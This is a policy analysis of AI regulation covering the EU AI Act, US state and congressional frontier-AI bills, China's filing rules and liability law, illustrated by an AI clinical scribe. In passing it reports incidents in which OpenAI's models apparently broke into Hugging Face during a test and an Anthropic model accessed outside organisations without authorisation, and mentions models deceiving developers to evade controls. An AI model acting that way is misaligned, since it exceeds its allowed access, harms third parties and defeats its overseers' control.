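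European companies already report such problems. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a white paper from October 2025, found that they struggled most where the AI Act overlaps with other laws, such as those on medical devices and machinery. Small companies often could not tell which rules applied to a particular use. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, Toffaletti asked for a delay because the standards and guidance companies needed were not ready. He is secretary general of the association that warned in 2023 against leaving compliance to small customers.

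Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that a rule for the largest developers would cover perhaps five to ten American companies. These developers could pass some of the cost on through higher prices, but forty scribe companies would no longer each have to investigate the same model. The scribe companies would still have to pay for their own clinical tests.

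## What does European Union law require of model providers?

The EU's AI Act, which came out of the 2023 dispute, sets separate duties for models and for their uses. It entered into force in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can already enforce the duties on model providers, while the main rules for high-risk products don't apply until December 2027. Most model providers only have to document their models, respect copyright and share information. Only providers of the most advanced models have to reduce risks, mainly large-scale dangers rather than errors in clinical notes.

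### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That is about enough to train a model with one billion parameters, which is small today, on a large dataset. The figure is a guideline and doesn't bind courts. A model above it may fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile model below it may still be covered.

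Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official text of the amended Act, every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties;
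- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 53 does not require a model to perform well. A provider whose model missed one medication change in ten could comply by documenting the model properly. So for everyday errors, the article does not set a minimum level of safety like the one in Laufer and colleagues' game. It may still improve safety indirectly by helping customers recognise a safer model.

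Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. A scribe company that downloads a small open-weight model can therefore examine the weights but has no right under Article 53 to an explanation of them.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. Systemic risk means roughly that the model is as capable as the most advanced models and could do harm across the EU. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it, which can happen well before release. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation, but it must meet the extra duties unless the Commission agrees.

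The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. This partly answers the objection that a small model such as o1-mini can outperform bigger ones and still avoid regulation, but someone first has to notice how capable the small model is.

Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

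The Commission's examples of systemic risk do not include a drug left out of a clinical note, even if the same model makes this error in thousands of clinics. A lawyer could argue that an error on that scale endangers public health, which the Act's definition of systemic risk covers, but most of the Commission's examples are rarer and more extreme harms.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't state how much systemic risk is acceptable or which tests are good enough. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice to fill in these details, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes the Code's three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

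A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework explaining which risks it would accept and which safeguards it would add as its models become more capable. Before it releases a model, it must test the model against this framework and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The company must also protect the weights from theft and keep monitoring for problems after release. It must send a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

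Each company chooses its own limits, so the chapter requires a serious safety process more than a fixed level of safety. This is sensible for risks that nobody can measure well yet. But a company racing its competitors has a reason to choose loose limits, and the AI Office needs enough expertise to recognize when limits are too loose.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X, the company behind the Grok chatbot, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. (The list of more than 180 signatories that the Commission published in August belongs to a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

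Meta must still meet every duty in the Act, but it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph notes that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. In the first year, it treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment.

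Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. A company that follows an official European technical standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, but following the Code doesn't create that presumption.

### What a scribe company can demand from its supplier

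The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a provider must give companies that build on its model. The provider must tell a scribe company, for example, which tasks the model is for, what uses are allowed, how many parameters the model has, how long an input it accepts and what kinds of data it was trained on. The list doesn't include the results of safety tests. The AI Office can ask for those, but the scribe company, which has to make the product work in a clinic, has no clear right to them.

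The scribe company could argue that it is entitled to more, because Article 53 also requires the information to give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A provider that knew its model tended to omit medication changes in long conversations, and didn't disclose this, would arguably break that rule. The provider could reply that the details are trade secrets, which the same article protects.

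Providers must keep the information up to date, but neither text requires them to announce a model update in advance or keep the old version available for testing.

The Act's high-risk rules, which do not apply yet, will give some application developers a stronger right. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a component of a high-risk product will have to agree in writing to provide the information, technical access and other help that the product's maker needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added a fine for companies that don't.

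It is also unclear whether a scribe is a high-risk product. AI in a medical product is generally high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component of it. Under the amendments, software solely for user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function. The maker of a scribe that only drafts notes for a doctor to sign would presumably put it in that group. But the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people's health, and a wrong dose in a note can endanger a patient. It would be harder to argue that a scribe that suggests diagnoses or doses falls outside the high-risk rules.

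### What the scribe company owes, and how it can complain

Even without the high-risk rules, the scribe company has some duties under the Act. It must help its staff learn to use AI competently. It may also have to put a machine-readable mark in the text its product generates. The deadline for products already on sale was 2 December 2026. Adapting the model to medical language rarely makes the company a model provider, because the adaptation would generally have to use more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Medical device and data protection law apply separately.

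A national authority supervises the scribe company, while the AI Office supervises the company's model supplier. If OpenAI sold its own scribe, the AI Office would normally supervise both the model and the product, so an investigator who found a fault in the product could also check whether the model caused it. A national authority investigating an independent company's scribe would need the AI Office's help to do this.

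If the supplier breaks Articles 53 to 55, the scribe company can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the procedure. The company signs a form in any official EU language, shows that it builds on the model and explains what the supplier did wrong, with evidence if possible. The AI Office handles complaints confidentially but does not accept anonymous ones through this channel. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company before closing the case.

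A complaint can start an investigation, but it doesn't bring compensation. A victim has to seek that under other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive. The scribe company can easily show that a document is missing, but it has little chance of proving that the provider neglected cybersecurity or tested the model badly, because it never sees that work.

Complaining also creates a free-rider problem. If a complaint succeeds, all forty scribe companies from the earlier example get better information, but only the company that filed it pays the lawyers and risks its relationship with a supplier it depends on. Each company would rather wait for another to complain, so the AI Office probably shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a sign that developers are getting what they need.

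### What the Commission can do to a provider

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on newly released models began. Its AI Office plans to start with technical talks with providers rather than penalties, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the talks aren't enough, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict sales of the model or have the provider withdraw or recall it. When a provider offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter, an option Christoph compares to EU competition law.

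The European Commission can evaluate models under detailed rules that took effect on 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. Evaluators can get at least as much access as the provider's own staff to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. The Commission's decision has to specify the technical means of access and a deadline. According to the European Union's English text, it can also set a minimum speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to use.

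The Commission can also tell a provider to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. Otherwise the provider could learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it checks whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. In urgent cases, it can act on preliminary evidence of a breach before it opens formal proceedings, for example to keep a dangerous model off the market.

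Fines can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading information or refuses access to its model. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15 percent of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

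Withdrawing a model could cost its provider more than a fine, but it would also force every scribe company that had built on the model to find another and repeat its clinical tests. Hospitals might lose the product in the meantime. The more products depend on a model, the more reluctant the Commission is likely to be to remove it, and a provider may count on that reluctance.

### The first requests for information

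The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. A law firm's account on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late, because two news outlets had reported the requests by 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the European Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Other providers were not asked because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

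The Commission also asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about copyright, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. These companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

Arab48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies. The Commission has not named the recipients of its requests, and a request does not mean that a company broke the law. There is no public sign of a fine so far.

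A few days later it became clear that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. These requests may be the August ones and not a second round, since Virkkunen described almost the same topics both times.

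Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Most of its duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the model with the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't assume such a model is exempt.

The Commission's guidelines give her some support. They count a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps build the next commercial model might meet the first condition. It is less clear whether a model that only takes part in a test would meet either, though a break-in at another company could affect people's rights. If a court rejects the Commission's view, the Act will not cover the kind of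 internal use in which some of the most serious incidents of 2026 took place.

The AI Office has few people for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the office has 145 staff, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. These two teams have about two people for each company that received a request, and they also have other work. The Commission wants to hire 38 more people, but this depends on the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office more products to supervise, with a general instruction that the Commission should provide adequate staff and money.

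### Why the rules for products come later

The high-risk rules should originally have started to apply in August 2026, alongside the Commission's new powers over providers. The amendments pushed them back, and the main dates are now as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
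| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late, so companies faced higher costs than the EU had expected. The Commission did not need either of these to supervise a few dozen model providers.

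This order makes sense for weapons and models that escape control, because product rules would add little protection. It is less useful for everyday errors. Until the high-risk rules begin, the Act sets no minimum accuracy for the scribe or the model inside it. The supplier must tell the scribe company what the company needs to meet its own obligations under the Act, but those obligations are light for now, so the supplier's duty is weaker too.

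Once the high-risk rules apply, developers of high-risk medical software will have to meet accuracy requirements, while their model providers will still have no matching requirement for everyday errors. In Laufer and colleagues' game, a weak minimum standard can backfire in this situation. Two features of the Act reduce that danger. Many of the high-risk rules require work from developers themselves, such as risk management, rather than just setting a result the product must reach. The written agreements under Article 25(4) will also let developers demand help from model providers.

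The delay also gives companies an incentive to launch early and then change little, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If switching to a newer model counts as a significant change, a company has a reason to keep the old one even when the new one makes fewer mistakes. The 2030 deadline limits this exemption for systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals. Some companies will also have to switch sooner because providers retire old models.

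Critics who want stronger enforcement concentrate on the providers. Before August, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wants the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a disaster.

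The EU also faces political pressure not to fine American companies. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine for an American model provider would probably provoke a similar reaction. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, the compliance manager Antonija Vojnović doubts that the Act will bring major change and thinks that people's awareness of how AI tools handle their data may matter more.

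The secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked for the delay to the rules that burden its members, while the Alliance complained that Europe had met the Hugging Face break-in with "silence". These positions are consistent with each other, because application developers in Laufer and colleagues' game earn the most when the law binds only the model provider. The AI Act comes fairly close to doing that until December 2027.

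## How do the United States and China place duties on model developers?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Three states have placed duties on the companies that train the most advanced models, and Congress is considering stronger duties. The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements and, in June 2026, on restrictions aimed at individual companies. China regulates the services that companies offer to the public and, through them, the underlying models.

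### Three states with nearly the same law

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that New York's governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

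According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three laws cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The scribe company is far outside this group. The Illinois law also does not target the AI tools that most businesses build or customise, according to Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

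A large developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to Brookings, the framework in California must explain how the company finds and reduces catastrophic risks, governs itself, protects unreleased weights and would respond to an incident. The company also publishes a report with each new model, listing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It chooses its own risk limits, much as it would under the EU's Code of Practice, but it breaks the law if it ignores them.

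To count as a catastrophe, a single incident must cause more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that omitted a drug from thousands of separate notes would probably never meet this threshold, however many patients it harmed in total.

The rules on reporting incidents have a similar limit. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and New York gives 72 hours. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state definitions require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property, unless a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so it is doubtful that these laws would have required OpenAI to report it.

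The main difference between the states is that Illinois makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York don't require an outsider to check whether a company follows its own framework. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in *United States*, California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

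State fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes enforcement in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical. The AI Act's maximum fines, which rise with a company's turnover, are far higher. A state fine may still hurt a company's reputation more than its finances, and journalists and courts can hold a company to the framework it has published.

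According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a national standard built by the states, which it calls "reverse federalism". The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* also describes them as a coordinated set that is pulling American regulation towards the European model. However, the three laws contain nothing like Annex XII, so the scribe company can read what its supplier publishes but has no right of its own to information about the model.

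States have also regulated uses. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts these laws with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with algorithmic decisions about people and had no threshold for computing power.

### The plan to divide power by layer

Two members of the House of Representatives have proposed dividing federal and state power over AI by separating the development of models from their use. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, federal law would override any state law that specifically targeted the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, their general laws would still apply, and victims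 could still sue under common law.

A state could therefore have told hospitals how to check a scribe's notes, but it could not have told the model provider how to train the model. This has some appeal because a provider trains one model for the whole country and can't easily follow fifty sets of instructions, while a hospital is in one state and already follows that state's rules. The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

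The federal half of the draft, however, dealt with catastrophic risk. If a model kept leaving drugs out of clinical notes, federal law would not have required the provider to fix it, and a state could not have passed a law requiring the fix. Apart from lawsuits, states could have acted only on the applications, and that kind of rule can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game.

The boundary was also hard to draw. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two more California laws that the draft would have affected. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which clearly concerns how they build a model. The other requires hidden marks in AI-generated content, and the draft would have overridden only parts of it. Developers build these marks into the system, but the marks are meant to help people who see the content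 later.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the clause in court against other state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

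The sponsors split the draft into separate bills, and the safety part became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It dropped much of the original draft's override of state law. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the new bill would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for frontier models, and would generally leave the regulation of deployment and use to the states. The bill would still displace the central duties in SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law.

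On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that goes further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would override weaker state laws and keep stricter ones. A state could regulate both models and uses if its rules were at least as strict as federal law, which would largely remove the division by layer. A provider could still face several sets of rules, and it might follow the strictest everywhere because it sells the same model in every state.

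### Three bills in Congress

Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI in early December 2026, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
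|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
| Stage | Revised version of a July bill | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |

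The details of FRONTIER come from the July version, so some may have changed. A second *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it deploys a new model. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending must also keep a licensed independent verifier, which judges whether its precautions are good enough.

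The two higher tiers resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending, but FRONTIER adds a revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold almost nothing would need neither a framework nor a verifier, even if it was running very dangerous experiments. If it never deployed a model, it would mainly have to report incidents. The bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if no one is harmed, so a company in OpenAI's position in July would probably have had to report it.

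The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the regulator to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better training methods made a model dangerous at 10^25 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

Under the bill, precautions are adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would be worth $50 billion to the public and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the precautions would be adequate. Many people would reject that trade, especially those who would suffer in the disaster and get little of the benefit.

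The penalties under FRONTIER are much heavier than those under state laws. They can reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that went 100 days without publishing its framework could owe $100 million. In California, the same failure might count as one violation and cost $1 million.

MONITOR goes further by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. It would at least give companies a formal procedure, and the government would decide before anybody had built a product on the model. But it would also delay improvements. If a new model made fewer mistakes in clinical notes, that improvement would have to wait for approval along with the model's other capabilities.

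A separate bill from Rep. Josh Gottheimer would have the National Security Agency review advanced models and would limit the wait for developers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from slow reviews, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

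Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release or internal use, including research models that a company never means to sell. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, however, so evaluators would also need to supervise how the company runs its tests. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

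SAFE would also let the regulator slow development by limiting how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and by requiring a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. In Gan's model of a race between three labs, a common rule achieves far more than one lab slowing down alone. Of the three bills, only SAFE could impose such a rule, though it could not bind foreign labs that stay out of the American market.

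Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed SAFE in early 2027, most duties would begin in the second half of 2028, after the first Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Beyer as saying that the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text.

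The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a way to shut their systems down. Rep. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it probably would not have applied to that incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, while the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

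Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next one. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is too few to override a presidential veto, so a new law needs either President Trump's signature or many Republican votes. SAFE had one Republican sponsor. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

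### A voluntary accord with a deadline

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in mid-September Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Tam describes the accord as part of a federal approach that favours voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

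The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. That may be acceptable for a first round, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. But it also lets a company agree on an auditor and the scope of the work while the requirements are still vague.

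These audits should start at least a year before those in Illinois. A company that breaks a voluntary promise doesn't face a statutory fine, though the White House can pressure it in other ways. The accord also does little for application developers unless the companies publish the audit results or share them with customers.

### When the government restricted a model that others relied on

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk reports that the order created a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and that it explicitly did not authorise mandatory licences. But the administration can still put strong pressure on developers. In the same month, it used export controls to make Anthropic deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models.

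Anthropic couldn't apply that rule to foreigners alone, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers, whom the government did not want to cut off. The government lifted the restriction within weeks.

A business whose product called one of the two models had to switch to another model or stop. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so companies that had been slow to upgrade probably noticed little. Companies that had adopted the newest models quickly or needed abilities that the older ones lacked were the most exposed. There is no good public estimate of their losses. Anthropic is one of the largest suppliers of models to businesses, but it is unclear how much of those businesses' spending went to these two models.

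The switch can also create a safety problem for a scribe company, because its prompt and clinical checks are designed for a particular model. Asgari and colleagues found that even a sensible-looking change to the process can add serious errors, and replacing the whole model overnight is a bigger change. The company would have to choose between suspending the service and sending hospitals notes from a model it had not tested properly. An order meant to reduce the danger from a model's most advanced abilities could therefore increase everyday errors in clinics.

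Withdrawing a model that many products share also disrupts the harmless ones. Regulators therefore have reason to make withdrawal orders as narrow as possible and to give notice when the danger allows it. But this is a weak reason to rule such orders out, because a model that is helping someone attack a power grid may be dangerous enough to justify the disruption.

FRONTIER's July version would add some of these protections. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the risk was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on new findings. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The summary doesn't mention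 a right to a hearing for businesses that depend on the model, even though a hospital, for example, could go 45 days without a tool.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill might not have prevented the events of June, since officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

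The informal controls continued after June. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants federal safety rules, wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Providers can't design a model to meet unknown criteria, and their customers can't plan around them. The administration has nevertheless opposed states that tried to publish their own criteria. In February the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

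### China registers services for the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, and exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public. The measures therefore cover a chatbot that gives patients medical advice, but may not cover an AI scribe that a hospital uses only for its own staff.

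In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. In practice, a company with its own model files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An application that only calls a model that has already been filed can complete a lighter registration with the regulator's local office, and it must display the model's name and filing number. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications.

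Chinese rules and standards differ on whether an application must use a filed model. The Interim Measures require base models to come from lawful sources. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, was stricter and required a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model to use a filed one. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, covers mostly the same topics but appears to omit this requirement. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators can still use it when they assess a service.

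Even without that sentence, application developers have a strong incentive to use a filed model. Doing so gives them the lighter route, whereas using an unfiled model means completing the full assessment and answering for a model they did not train. The filing also helps the provider sell its model. The drawback is the same one American businesses discovered in June. If a provider lost its filing, every application that relied on it for registration would be in trouble too.

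China also sets minimum safety scores, which the American laws and the AI Act do not do for general-purpose models. Under TC260-003, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and illegal business conduct, but for certain services, including medical information, the list also covers inaccurate and unreliable answers. The Chinese rules therefore come closer to covering everyday errors than SB 53 does, though a 90 percent score on general questions is weak evidence that a model will record the right dose.

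## Can liability and insurance make model providers pay for harm done through applications?

A patient who gets the wrong dose because of an error in a clinical note would usually have to sue for compensation. Lawsuits can also make products safer. If courts make a model provider pay for injuries its model helps cause, the provider has a reason to prevent them even where no regulator requires it.

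### Who can a patient sue over a wrong dose?

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 5 milligrams of a blood thinner, the AI scribe's draft says 15, the doctor signs it, and the patient has a serious bleed. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. The claim is easiest to make against the doctor who signed the note, and the hospital is usually liable for its staff's negligence. The scribe company may be negligent if it never tested how well its product records doses. The claim is hardest to make against the model provider, because the patient would have to show that the provider knew or should have known that its model sometimes changes numbers, could have fixed this or warned its customers, and could foresee this kind of use.

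It is also hard to prove who caused the error. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that when an AI system acts partly on its own, nobody can easily connect the harm to one human decision, so developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users can all deny responsibility. They want courts to treat the system's observable features, including its safety design, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. For a scribe, experts could test some of the possible causes by running the recording many times with other prompts and other models to see which change removes the error. But the provider may have retired the original model by then.

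Under product liability, the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. It is unclear how far this covers software in the United States, because Mukherjee and Chang note that an influential summary of American law describes products as tangible property.

The patient has no contract with the scribe company or the provider. The hospital may be able to sue the scribe company for breaking a promise about accuracy, and the scribe company may have a similar claim against the provider. These contracts affect who finally pays.

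### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European rules will soon be much better for the patient. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive will continue to cover older products.

The new Directive counts software as a product. Its preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, includes software used over the internet and counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a publisher isn't liable under the Directive for a wrong dose in an e-book. A scribe company might argue that a clinical note is also just information, but the patient's complaint would be about the software that wrote it.

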